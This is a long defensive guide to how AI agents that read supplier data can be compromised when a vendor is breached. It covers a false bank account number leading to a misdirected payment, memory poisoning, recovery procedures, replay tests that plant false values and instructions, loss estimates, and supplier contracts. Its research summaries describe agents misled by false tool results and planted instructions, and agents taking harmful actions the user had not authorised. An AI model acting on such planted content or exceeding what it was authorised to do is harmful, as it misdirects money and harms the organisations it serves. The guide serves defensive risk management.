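Test records work best against bulk changes. If t of N records are tests and an attacker alters k records at random, the chance of altering at least one test is about 1 − (1 − t/N)^k. With 20 tests among 2,000 records, that chance is 33% for an attacker who alters 40 records and 1% for one who alters a single record. A real attacker wouldn't choose at random, and one who looks for large unpaid invoices will skip the invented firms in the test records unless those firms have convincing invoices too.

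A customer usually can't add records to a data vendor's database, but it can regularly request its own company's record and check it against what it knows to be true. The request should use the same connector and identifying text as the agent's requests. Otherwise the check could miss answers meant only for agents, like Alibaba's.

### Why revoking the token is not enough

On Thursday, a day after the CRM provider revoked the stolen token, another invoice arrives from the parts maker. The agent reads the right account number in the CRM, then finds its own note that the account ends in 4471. The accounting system also has that false number. Because two sources contradict the CRM, the agent may decide that the CRM is out of date and use its own valid token to change it back. The false number would then be in the CRM again, this time under the name of the manufacturer's agent, even though the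 attacker has lost all access.

If the manufacturer has a log, it can find everything the false number affected by searching for the parts maker's record between Monday morning and Wednesday. Within minutes, it would find the payment, the note, the summary, the ticket and the accounting entry. Without a log, it can still find the payment by looking for the attacker's account in its bank statements, but it would miss the note, which will cause the next fraudulent payment.

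A false risk rating would be much harder to trace. Say the agent compared 300 firms over those three days and rejected some of them because of their ratings. The rejections don't appear on any bank statement, and the data vendor's records are correct again. The manufacturer would have to repeat all 300 comparisons or leave some wrong decisions in place. If nobody knew when the tampering began, the manufacturer might have to repeat months of comparisons.

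### The recovery procedure

The order of the removal steps matters because a deleted copy can return within hours if an agent or a nightly update is still running.

1. Cut off the source. The company disables the connector, pauses the agents that use it and stops automatic copying between systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends making shared storage read-only and blocking outgoing connections, since these steps stop the spread even before anyone knows where the malicious content is. Investigators should save the logs and a copy of the agents' memory before anyone deletes anything.

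2. Revoke tokens. This includes the supplier's refresh tokens and any credentials stored in the affected records. The company's own agents should get new tokens too, but only at the end.

3. Fix the time window. It should start at the earliest moment when the attacker could have changed something, which may be long before the first known theft. At Salesloft, the intruder was in the GitHub account in March and the thefts began in August. The window for the source ends when the company cuts it off, but the window for each copy stays open until someone removes that copy.

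4. Find the actions that used affected items. Starting from the altered records, investigators follow the log to each action, then to whatever the agent wrote, and then to the agents that read it. If they can't tell which records the attacker altered, they have to treat everything from that source within the window as suspect.

5. Delete or rebuild the derived copies. It is safer to rebuild an index or summary from restored data than to edit it. Memories need more care, because they mix good and bad material.

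6. Reverse or review the actions. The finance department asks the bank to recall the payment, tells the parts maker, and pays the right account. A person should review decisions that have no simple reversal, such as dropping a supplier.

7. Reconnect under test. The connector comes back with read-only access, and a program compares its answers with the test records and the company's own list. The agent then handles old invoices without permission to pay them. It gets its write access back only if the results are right and the false value doesn't return.

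For the fifth step, the source of a memory is a better guide than its wording. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean a poisoned memory. Deleting entries from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing. A breached supplier may well leave a malicious instruction inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. No automatic method could handle such entries, and the project sets them aside for a person to review.

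Asking the agent to clean its own memory is risky. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they also kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. Even with the same memory system and model (A-MEM and GPT-5.5), the rate was 93% in one agent product and 24% in another. The agents received only a general request, so a precise list of entries from the log might have improved the results.

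In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs that follow such a log. They used 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, and identified the faulty memories for every method. Deleting the memories that the agent had retrieved led to a correct answer in 34% of cases, and wiping the whole memory did so in 41%. Tracing which steps depended on the faulty memories and redoing only those led to a correct answer in 85%. However, the error came back in 27% of the repaired cases when the agent repeated the task. Redoing nearly every step cut that to 7%, but took about four times as many calls to the model. For payments, the extra calls cost little compared with a second loss.

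Redoing steps is safe only when they have no effect outside the agent's own systems. Wang and colleagues' method can't take back a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat outside actions, unless the software recorded which ones had already happened. If the manufacturer restored its agent to Monday morning and let it run, the agent might pay Monday's honest invoices again. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Leymann and colleagues (2026) instead use a log to reverse an agent's actions, which they found at least 1.5 times faster than having a language model work out the recovery. Some actions can't be reversed, though. A bank can ask for the €48,200 back, but by Thursday the attacker has probably moved it.

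## Measuring how much an agent depends on a source

Before a breach, a company can work out which suppliers could harm it most. It lists what its agents read, tests how their actions change when a source is missing or false, and estimates what the changed actions would cost before anyone noticed.

### Listing the sources

A company that looks for outside products containing AI in its single sign-on system, which lets employees enter many products with one login, will miss most of them. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports that about 1,280 outside products contained AI in the environments studied, and only about 282 of those were behind single sign-on. The figures come from a report linked to Reco, which sells security for agents. Many products gained their AI features through an ordinary update, so nobody at the customer decided to adopt them. In a survey of 173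 people in financial services, covered in MBA Newslink's *Ncontracts*, 72% were only partly aware of which of their vendors used AI.

A better method is to compare three records: the connectors and tokens in each product's administration screen, the agents' logs for the past month or two, and the list of suppliers the company pays. The logs will show sources that nobody had listed. A connector that never appears in the logs is probably worth removing.

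Fourth parties are harder to find, because usually only the supplier can name them. It helps to ask the supplier where each field comes from, because a data vendor may readily name the cloud company that hosts its database without mentioning the firm that sells it account numbers.

AI features inside existing products need their own entries. If the CRM provider adds a feature that summarises call notes, and the invoice agent reads the summaries, the agent depends on the model that writes them and on everyone who can edit a note.

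For each source, the company records which of the agent's actions the source can influence, whether an independent substitute exists, and how soon someone would notice tampering. The table shows some entries for the invoice agent.

| Source | Who could alter it | Actions it can change | Independent substitute | Who would notice, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details in the CRM | The CRM provider, or any product with a suitable write token | Who receives the money | The manufacturer's own list of paid accounts | An unpaid supplier, perhaps after a month |
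| Data vendor's risk rating | The vendor and the firms it buys from | Whether a payment goes to a person for review | Another rating, if it uses different data | Possibly nobody |
| Payment policy on the shared drive | The drive provider, or anyone with editing rights | When the agent pays and who must approve | A signed copy in the finance department | An employee who knows the policy |
| AI summaries in the CRM | The CRM provider, its model company, anyone who can edit notes | Which invoices look urgent or disputed | The original notes | An employee who reads the notes |

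It makes sense to give each important field its own entry, because a false account number and a false postcode from the same vendor do very different amounts of harm. The entries should also cover indirect influence. The Hacker News recommends asking what an agent can reach through other products, data stores and agents, and warns that the agent's own settings screen rarely shows this.

If nobody can name a person or program that would notice a false value, the company should write "unknown" in the last column and base its estimates on a long delay before detection.

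### Published ways to score dependence

Most published methods come from finance, where regulators have long worried about failures at shared suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts AI components by how critical they are to a service and how easily the company could manage without them. A component is "substitutable" if another provider could replace it in time, "degradable" if the service could continue with a manual process or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. Critical, irreducible components go in the top tier, which calls for the board's attention and an exit plan.

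The invoice agent would go one tier lower if employees could check and pay invoices themselves. But Shelby warns that a documented fallback is worthless if the company no longer has the staff or skills to run it. If the manufacturer has since cut its finance department from eight people to two, the agent probably belongs in the top tier.

In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, suggests indicators such as the number of critical services that rely on one provider and the time and cost of switching. The Board found little evidence that authorities were assessing in depth how easily providers could be replaced.

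EU supervisors collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts and assessed each provider's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily others could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The resulting list of critical providers, which PwC Legal reproduces, includes the data sellers Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk as well as the large cloud companies.

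Singapore's financial regulator has proposed that firms keep a register of their AI systems, record in it the data and other systems each one depends on, and rate each one by impact, complexity and reliance (Mondaq, *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*). The regulator was still reviewing comments on the proposal when Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* was published.

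| Method | What it assesses | Basis | Treatment of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby | One AI component in one service | Judgement, in four tiers | Sets a limit for wrong outputs as well as outages |
| Financial Stability Board | A whole financial sector's reliance on AI providers | Counts, market shares, switching costs | No separate supplier indicator |
| EU supervisors | Technology providers to financial firms | Contract registers and supervisors' assessments | No separate criterion |
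| Singapore's proposal | One AI system in one firm | Ratings of impact, complexity and reliance | No separate rating |

These methods are useful for deciding where to look first, but they mainly measure what happens when a supplier stops working. Two interchangeable data vendors protect the manufacturer from an outage at either one, but not from false data if both rely on the same fourth party. Shelby comes closest to covering false data, recommending that companies test outputs against known answers and decide in advance how much error counts as a failure. But the scoring is qualitative, and Shelby leaves a numerical score for future work.

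### The replay test

A replay test measures dependence directly. In a separate copy of the system, the company reruns tasks the agent has already done, changing only what one source returns. The copy's payment and email tools record each request without carrying it out. The false values must never enter the live CRM.

The test needs saved copies of what the agent originally read. If the agent looked up live data again, its action might change only because a price had changed. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a fixed list of saved answers isn't enough, because the agent may ask something different on another run. A dated copy of the database handles this better. The company also has to reset the agent's memory and every record the agent can change. Otherwise, the agent may find that an invoice is already paid and refuse to pay it again.

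Each task then runs in four versions:

1. **Unaltered.** The agent receives the original data.
2. **Source removed.** The source returns an error or an empty result.
3. **False value.** One field contains something plausible but wrong.
4. **Planted instruction.** The record is true but also contains text telling the agent to do something else.

The unaltered version needs several runs, because agents vary even when nothing has changed. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, on problems with financial data, an agent reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. More runs reveal more variation. If an agent gives its usual decision 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only 43%. Every version therefore needs the same number of runs, and only changes beyond the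 normal variation count as dependence.

The company should compare actions as well as final decisions. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, involving a trade with a negative price, the agent chose "quarantine" in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. For the invoice agent, the comparison should cover the account, amount, date and approval, plus any extra emails or saved notes.

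#### Removing the source

When the source is missing, a good agent stops and asks a person, or finds the fact in another approved source, instead of guessing. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) withholds pieces of essential evidence to find the smallest number that must be missing before an agent acts unsafely. It also warns that an agent that always refuses would get a perfect safety score without doing any work, so the company should count completed tasks too.

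Measuring dependence only by removing a source can badly understate how much an agent relies on it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 on a set of questions when its search tool worked and 52.7 when the tool returned nothing, a drop of about 13 points. When the tool kept returning misleading passages, as a compromised tool could, the score fell to 2.8, a drop of 63 points.

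#### Inserting false values

Changing one thing at a time helps show what an agent depends on. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that choose actions using stored records of past results. It swapped the scores between actions in some tests and moved records to new positions in others, to see which change affected the choice. It also showed that two systems with identical accuracy can respond differently to the same change, so an agent's accuracy on ordinary work does not measure its dependence on a source.

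The false value should arrive through the usual connector, because Yang, Song and colleagues found that models accepted wrong calculations much more often from a tool than from the user. The value should also stay false for the whole task, since a breached supplier won't correct it when the agent asks again. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered results from data tools while leaving the underlying tables intact. For example, an agent looking for the best-selling shop got the right revenue figure with the wrong shop's name. Success on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software. Repeating the task often fixed the answer when only one result was false, but agents sometimes checked and still gave the wrong answer when later results could be false too.

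In 14% to 26% of Tao and Yin's runs with altered data, the agent never received an altered result, often because it hadn't called the affected tool. A company that includes such runs will underestimate how readily its agent acts on false data it receives. The company should separately record how often the agent reads the source and how often the agent's action changes after it reads a false value.

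If one supplier runs several sources, some tests should falsify their results together. Yang, Song and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact with one tool and using it in a calculation with another. The models got more than 98% right when both tools returned correct results, and 20% to 26% right when both returned false ones.

#### Inserting instructions

The instruction tests need many wordings, including some that have already worked on similar models, and a way to tell whether the planted text caused an action. *AgentSentry* (2026), a proposed defence, repeats an agent's step without side effects, sometimes with the user's request replaced by neutral text and sometimes with the tool data cleaned. If the agent still tries to send an email without the user's request, but not with the cleaned data, the original data probably caused the email.

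### Choosing enough tasks, and the right ones

If the agent handles 100 tasks with false values and never pays the wrong account, its true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as about 3%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which says that when a test finds no failures in S independent runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/S. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the rule to show that claiming a rate below 1% requires a few hundred runs. Looser claims require fewer. For a simulated robot, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure support a rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

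The runs have to be different tasks, because replaying one invoice 300 times only shows how the agent treats that invoice. A single failure changes the calculation, so the company can't leave it out and still make the same claim.

Running the same tasks with both true and false data also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that out of 300 tasks, 60 go wrong only with the false value and four go wrong only with the true one. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, compares the 60 with the four and leaves out the 236 tasks that had the same outcome both times. If the counts had been 32 and 32, the test would have shown no effect from the false value.

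A random sample of past work will contain mostly routine tasks. If the manufacturer makes 3,000 payments a month and six are for $500,000 each, a random sample of 300 has about a 53% chance of including none of them. The test set should therefore be chosen to include every kind of costly action, along with new suppliers, recently changed accounts, conflicting records and missing fields.

The results for large payments should also stay separate from the rest, because a low overall error rate can hide a large loss. Suppose a false record diverts five of the six large payments and 1% of the other 2,994, which average $7,000. The agent has misdirected only about 35 of 3,000 payments, or 1.2%, but they add up to $2.71 million, and the five large ones account for 92% of that.

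Ordinary measures of success can hide this sort of harm. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models reached the user's goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs on office tasks, but in 11.4% of all runs the agent reached the goal and also did something harmful that the user hadn't authorised. Attack success rates can mislead too. In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), picking the false memories most likely to fool an agent raised the attack success rate by 17.8 percentage points over random picks, but raised the harm by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

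### Estimating the loss

The results of the inventory and the replay test can go into a simple formula:

loss given a compromise = actions before detection × share using the source × share of records altered × share of those actions that change × share not caught × loss per action

Suppose the manufacturer's US subsidiary makes 100 payments a day, averaging $8,000 each, and its agent takes the account number from a data vendor for 60% of them. An attacker alters 5% of the vendor's records. In the replay test, the agent followed a false number half the time and otherwise stopped after detecting a conflict with another document.

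If someone discovers the tampering after four days, the agent will have made 400 payments by then. Of these, 240 used the vendor, 12 involved an altered record and six went to the wrong account, for a loss of $48,000. The subsidiary could also have an employee call the payee on a known number before any payment to a new or changed account. The table assumes the call catches 90% of the wrong payments.

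| Time until detection | Loss without the check | Loss with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | $48,000 | $4,800 |
| 30 days | $360,000 | $36,000 |

Thirty days may be the more realistic figure, because an honest supplier on 30-day terms has no reason to complain until its payment is late.

The formula is only an illustration. Multiplying the averages is valid if the factors are independent, and an attacker has every reason to make sure they aren't:

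- The attacker will prefer large payments. If the altered 5% of records account for 40% of the money, the average diverted payment is $64,000, and the 30-day loss without the check rises from $360,000 to $2.88 million.
- Some records are used much more than others. Altering 5% of records affects 5% of payments only if the agent uses every record equally often.
- The check may fail along with the source if the employee gets the phone number from the same vendor.
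- Greedy attacks probably end sooner. Diverting 200 payments will produce complaints faster than diverting two, so a large share of altered records and a long delay are unlikely to occur together.

The formula also leaves out clean-up costs and any later payments made using a saved copy of the false number. On the other hand, it assumes the bank recovers nothing.

Its main use is to show which factor is worth changing. Shortening detection from 30 days to 4 cuts the loss by a factor of 7.5, and the call-back check cuts it by a factor of 10. Doing both reduces the loss from $360,000 to $4,800.

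### The yearly chance of a compromise

To compare this loss with the yearly cost of a defence, the company also needs to know how likely an attacker is to tamper with the source in a given year, and nobody has a good figure for that.

The best-known statistic is the share of breaches that involve a third party. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that this share was 48% in Verizon's annual study, up from 30% the year before. It doesn't measure how likely a supplier is to be breached, because it would be the same whether one supplier in ten suffered a breach that year or one in 10,000. Counting victims exaggerates the number of breached suppliers, since one breach can produce hundreds of victims, as Salesloft's may have done. Investigators also reported no altered customer records in the known breaches, so the chance of tampering is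 lower than the chance of a breach by some unknown amount.

A company's own history can't establish how likely a supplier is to be tampered with. If the company has used 40 suppliers for five years without detecting any tampering, it has 200 supplier-years of experience, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% a year per supplier. The real chance could be far lower, or it could be higher if some tampering went unnoticed or if one event could hit many of those suppliers together.

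It therefore makes sense to try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the call-back check costs $5,000 a year in staff time. It saves $43,200 per compromise if the compromise is detected after four days, or $324,000 if it is detected after 30.

| Yearly chance of tampering | Average yearly saving, 4 days | Average yearly saving, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $216 | $1,620 |
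| 2% | $864 | $6,480 |
| 10% | $4,320 | $32,400 |

If the company takes 30 days to notice a false account number, the check pays for itself when the yearly chance of a vendor breach is above about 1.5%, but if it takes four days, the chance has to be above 11.6%. Here the company would probably learn more from finding out how quickly it would notice a false number than from paying for a better estimate of the breach risk.

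Firms can also have reasons to buy protection besides the average saving. For example, a small firm that could not survive a $360,000 loss might reasonably pay for the check even at 0.5%.

### Many agents, one supplier

A company that assesses its agents one at a time can miss its largest exposure. Suppose it accepts losses of up to $100,000 from the compromise of any one supplier. The invoice agent's estimated loss is $36,000 with the call-back check. A purchasing agent that uses the same vendor's records could lose $45,000, and an agent that sets customers' credit limits could lose $40,000. Each loss is within the limit, but one breach could affect all three agents and cost $121,000. For this reason, Shelby recommends adding up a company's uses of each provider.

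The same thing happens between companies. Suppose 100 firms each face a 2% yearly chance of a $360,000 loss from a compromised supplier. The table shows how the losses are distributed if the firms use separate suppliers or share them, assuming that a compromise affects all of a supplier's customers equally and that suppliers are compromised independently.

| Number of suppliers | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Loss from each compromise | Average yearly loss for all firms |
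|---|---|---|---|
| 100, with one customer each | 87% | $360,000 | $720,000 |
| 10, with ten customers each | 18% | $3.6 million | $720,000 |
| 1, with 100 customers | 2% | $36 million | $720,000 |

The average is the same in every row. An insurer covering firms with separate suppliers would pay a few modest claims in most years and could set its prices accordingly. If the firms shared one supplier, the insurer would usually pay nothing, but a breach would leave it owing $36 million at once. Each firm's odds are the same either way, but in a shared breach it would compete with 99 others for investigators, the supplier's help and perhaps the supplier's remaining money.

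*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how a compromised AI vendor could affect banks, calls this risk correlated "by construction", because direct competitors often use the same vendor. It adds that an attack that degrades a bank's credit decisions could continue for weeks before the losses became large enough to measure.

Estimates of how strong the correlation is in practice are mostly guesswork. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) assumed a plausible set of correlations between providers because there was too little data on past outages to estimate them. A supplier with many customers may also have better security than a small one, so moving to 100 obscure vendors could reduce the size of each loss but increase the number of losses. The firms would also still share fourth parties. The Financial Stability Board cites a UK survey in which the three most-used AI model providers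 made up 44% of those that financial firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

### Deciding what to do with a source

Comparing the removal and false-value tests gives a first estimate of how much an agent depends on a source. Removing the source shows roughly how much it helps the agent, and supplying false values shows how much damage it could do.

| | Removing the source changes little | Removing the source changes a lot |
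|---|---|---|
| **False values change few actions** | Accept it if it costs little, or drop it | Accept it, and arrange a fallback for outages |
| **False values change many actions** | Drop it | Restrict it or duplicate it |

The bottom-left case is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent pays the same invoices with or without the vendor's risk rating, but a false "high risk" label makes it hold up payments to good suppliers. The rating is then of very little use to the agent but gives attackers a way to disrupt its payments.

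A company can accept a source if the loss from tampering would stay within the company's limit under pessimistic assumptions, including that detection is slow, the attacker picks the largest payments, and every agent that shares the supplier is affected. If nobody knows how soon tampering would be discovered, the company should not accept the source for payments or anything else that is hard to reverse.

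A company should **restrict** a source if the agent needs it but the possible loss is too high. In the example, the call-back check reduces the 30-day loss to $36,000, but the loss is still $288,000 if the attacker targets the largest payments. The company could let the agent use the vendor's account numbers only for payments up to $10,000, and have an employee confirm every larger payment independently. If those confirmations never fail, and 90% of 45 diverted smaller payments are caught, the company would lose at most $45,000. That would leave $55,000 of its limit for the purchasing and credit agents, which together need $85,000, so it would have to restrict them as well.

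Adding a second source makes sense if a mistake would have serious consequences, the second source gets its data from a different place, and someone has time to settle disagreements between the two.

A company should **drop** a source if it adds little, or if no practical restriction brings the possible loss within the limit. It should first run the replay test on whatever will replace the source, because an agent that loses its data vendor may start relying on web search, which more people can tamper with.

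The company should repeat the test when it changes the agent's model, instructions or permissions, or when the supplier changes where its data comes from. It should also check transaction volumes now and then, because a source it accepted when the agent paid 20 small invoices a week may no longer be acceptable once the agent pays 100 a day.

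## What to require from suppliers

A company that decides to keep a source can ask the supplier for evidence of good security and for contract terms that will help if that security fails. It makes sense to require more from suppliers whose false data would do the most harm. For the manufacturer, those are the CRM provider and any vendor that supplies account numbers.

### What the usual documents cover

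| Evidence | What it examines | Period | Does it cover the accuracy of data that agents read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's own answers | The day the supplier fills it in | Only if the customer asks, and usually nobody checks the answer |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The design of the supplier's controls | One date | Partly, if it includes processing integrity |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The design of the controls and whether they worked | A stated period, often a year | Partly, if it includes processing integrity |
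| ISO 27001 certificate | The supplier's system for managing security risks | Three years, with yearly checks | No |
| Penetration test | What hired attackers can break into, within agreed limits | Days or weeks | No, unless the testers try to alter records |
| Inventory of AI components | The models, datasets and software in a product | One version of the product | No |

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. The accountant applies the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), written by the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. A Type 2 SOC 2 report describes each test and its result. A SOC 3 report leaves the tests out, so it is much less useful to a customer who wants to know what the auditor examined. A 2022 revision changed the guidance accompanying the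 criteria but not the criteria themselves, according to Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023).

An audit can cover any of the five categories in the title. The security category includes controls against improper alteration of information. The optional processing integrity category also covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The guidance suggests that a company supplying data should define each field, including its source, date and accuracy. It should also check incoming data, record what comes in and goes out, and protect stored records from corruption. A breach at a data vendor that did all this would be much easier to investigate.

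Even so, the auditor tests the vendor's controls and doesn't confirm that each record is true, and the vendor doesn't have to follow every point of the guidance. The auditor judges the controls against the vendor's "objectives", which in a SOC 2 audit come from its commitments to customers and the requirements for its system. If a vendor has never promised anything about its account numbers, the auditor has no such promise to test. Customers can improve later audits by getting one into the vendor's standard contract.

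Suppliers can leave processing integrity out of their audit reports. Lucidworks, which sells AI search products, has a Type 2 report for May 2025 to May 2026 that covers only security, availability and confidentiality. Search software helps determine which documents an agent reads, so a customer might well want the report to cover processing integrity too.

An ISO 27001 certificate covers only the parts of the business named in its scope, so a customer should check that the scope includes the product it uses. ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, has controls on the quality and provenance of data used in AI systems, but a data vendor may not count its ordinary database as part of an AI system.

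Penetration testers usually try to get in and see what they can reach. A customer could instead ask for them to use a connector's token to alter one test record, which the supplier then has to find. An inventory of AI components is most useful for finding fourth parties, such as the company whose model writes the CRM's summaries of call notes.

### Would any of them have revealed Klue's old token?

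Klue had several of these documents before attackers used a forgotten GitHub token to change its code. In a press release, Klue (2021) announced a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering security, availability and confidentiality. Klue's web page *SOC Type II Compliance* also lists yearly penetration tests by an outside firm and compliance with version 4.0 of ASVS, an OWASP standard for application security. The page refers to all five trust services criteria. Klue may have added the other two after 2021, or the page may describe the framework loosely. A customer would have to read the audit report to find out.

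The 2021 audit came too early to find a token that Klue issued in 2022. Later audits could have found it, because the criteria cover removing access and preventing unauthorised changes to systems, and Klue failed at both. But auditors often test only a sample. To use invented numbers, if Klue had 400 credentials and an auditor checked 25 at random, the chance of picking this token would be about 6% in one audit and 23% over four yearly audits. This assumes that the token was on the list Klue gave the auditor, which it may not have been if everyone had forgotten about it.

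The penetration tests also missed the token, even though Klue says they included regular audits of secrets (credentials such as passwords and tokens), possibly because such audits often search a company's own code and files. ISMS.online's *Klueless how a four year old credential led to a major hack* (2026) reports that Klue had issued the token to an outside company for the pilot, so Klue's files may not have contained a copy.

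ISMS.online argues that either of two ISO 27001 controls, on managing identities and on access rights, would have exposed the token if Klue had applied it consistently. That is probably true, but a certificate doesn't prove that a company applies every control consistently. (ISMS.online sells software for meeting ISO 27001.)

The standard documents were unlikely to reveal the token. A list of every active credential, with its owner, purpose, creation date and last use, would probably have revealed it if the list came from GitHub's own records rather than a hand-kept spreadsheet. Huntress describes the token as long disused. Obsidian Security's *SaaS Supply-Chain Attacks in the Agent Era* (2026) recommends considering any token for revocation after 90 days without use. Under that rule, this token would have come up for review years earlier.

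Few suppliers will give customers a full list of their credentials, and reasonably so, because it would help an attacker. They could instead give figures such as how many credentials can change the live product's code and how many of those have gone unused for 90 days. Klue has since banned personal access tokens on GitHub and moved to credentials that expire quickly. A customer can ask its other suppliers whether they have done the same.

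### The case for and against questionnaires

Obsidian Security's main objection to questionnaires is that they describe a supplier at one moment and don't show what the supplier's token is doing in the customer's tenant now. ISMS.online complains that many security teams approve a supplier once and then move on. Both companies sell alternatives to questionnaires, but the Klue breach supports their criticism. The victims included LastPass, HackerOne and Recorded Future, which presumably vet suppliers better than most companies do. If they had asked whether Klue revoked unused credentials, Klue might have answered yes in good faith.

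Still, questionnaires are cheap, and a small data vendor may have no audit report to offer. A customer can also ask about matters that audits leave out, and attach the answers to the contract so that a false one has consequences. Much depends on the questions. A supplier can answer "Do you revoke unused credentials?" from memory, but it has to go and look to answer these:

- What is the oldest active credential that can change the code of the service holding our tokens, and when did someone last use it?
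- Which employees and outside products can edit the fields our agent reads?
- Which firm supplies each of those fields?
- How long do you keep earlier values, and who could delete them?
- Does an agent ever get a different answer from a person who requests the same record?
- If someone altered a single record, how would you find out?

Asking six questions like these every year is probably more useful than asking 300 general ones once. It also helps if the customer keeps its own list of sources, because that list doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty or memory. According to Obsidian Security, companies with an up-to-date list could determine their exposure to the Drift breach on the day it became public, while others took weeks.

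### Contract terms

The notice clause is the first thing to change in most contracts. A clause that covers only "unauthorised access to personal data" may not apply when someone changes a company's bank account number. The contract should require the supplier to notify the customer when it suspects that an intruder was able to write to the customer's data or to the systems that deliver it, without waiting for proof that anything changed. The notice should list the tenants, fields and dates that may be affected.

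The deadline for notice matters because the time before notice arrives uses up part of any delay the customer has built in. If the manufacturer holds new account numbers for 14 days and the supplier gives notice within three days of becoming suspicious, the manufacturer can still stop payments to accounts changed in the 11 days before the suspicion arose. The notice should go to a named contact at the customer. Huntress notes that reading Klue's updates required a Klue account.

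The contract should also require the supplier to keep earlier values of important fields for at least a year, with the time and author of each change. A shorter period might not reach back to the start of a breach as slow as Salesloft's. The contract should set a deadline for giving the customer these histories, such as 24 hours, because Huntress found that a vendor's response time for missing logs can depend on the support contract.

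A signed export is a copy of the relevant records that the supplier signs and sends at regular intervals. The customer can compare current data with an export from before the breach, even if the intruder has rewritten the supplier's history, as long as the supplier's connector can't access the copy.

A supplier should name the fourth parties (its own suppliers) behind each data field and give notice before replacing one. A SOC 2 report is a poor substitute for this list because the audit can exclude fourth parties. The list should also include firms that hold the supplier's code or credentials, as GitHub did for Salesloft and Klue.

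Contracts rarely mention text written for agents, and Alibaba Cloud's instructions to its customers' agents are a good reason to add a clause about it. The clause could allow instructions only in tool descriptions and other fields that the supplier has listed. A complete ban wouldn't work because every MCP server has to describe its tools. The clause would also require notice before the text in these fields changes, and forbid any request for credentials or details of the customer's systems. The customer could detect unannounced changes to tool descriptions by comparing hashes.

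If the supplier suspects that someone has stolen its tokens, it should have to revoke all of them, including refresh tokens, within hours. The customer should also be able to revoke them without waiting for the supplier. Huntress warns that revoking an integration may not be enough and recommends also considering whether to end all active sessions.

The supplier should agree to help with recovery by identifying the altered records, restoring the earlier values and answering investigators' questions, for free or at a price fixed in advance. Compensation is of limited use because suppliers often cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the US subsidiary pays a data vendor $12,000 a year, a payout capped at that amount would cover about 3% of the $360,000 the subsidiary could lose in 30 days of undetected tampering.

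A small customer may not be able to negotiate any of these terms with a large SaaS provider, but it can still choose the product tier with the longest change history and limit what its agent does with the provider's data.

### Binding rules and official advice

| Text | Status | Is alteration of data that agents read covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU's DORA | Binding on financial firms in the EU | Data integrity in general, but not agents |
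| NIST SP 800-161 | Advice for private companies | Provenance and notice of compromises, but not agents' live records |
| *AI Data Security*, from CISA, the NSA and partners | Advice | Poisoned data, with measures that suit fixed datasets best |
| NIST's 2026 work on agents | Requests for comment and early proposals | Hidden instructions more than false records |
| FINRA's alert on Klue | Advice | No, it covers theft |

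The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It doesn't bind the manufacturer, but a supplier that also serves banks will probably have contract terms ready that the manufacturer can ask for.

DORA's definition of technology services includes data services that a firm receives on an ongoing basis, so it covers data vendors as well as SaaS providers. A financial firm must keep a register of all its contracts for such services, separate those that support critical or important functions from the rest, and report to its regulator at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets the templates for the register. It defines a supply chain as a sequence of contracts that starts with the direct provider, as reproduced in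 Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, so the register can include fourth parties.

Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, the firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on the same provider or closely connected ones. It must also assess whether long chains of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. These duties address outages better than false data, because two rival data vendors that share a fourth party are not obviously "closely connected".

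Every contract between a financial firm and a provider must include terms on the authenticity and integrity of data, and must oblige the provider to help with an incident for free or at a price agreed in advance. For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the firm audit rights, a transition period if it leaves, and notice of developments that might materially affect the provider's ability to meet agreed service levels. The firm must be able to end a contract if the provider has proven weaknesses in how it protects data integrity. It must also design its network connections so that it can cut them instantly, which would help with the first step of a recovery.

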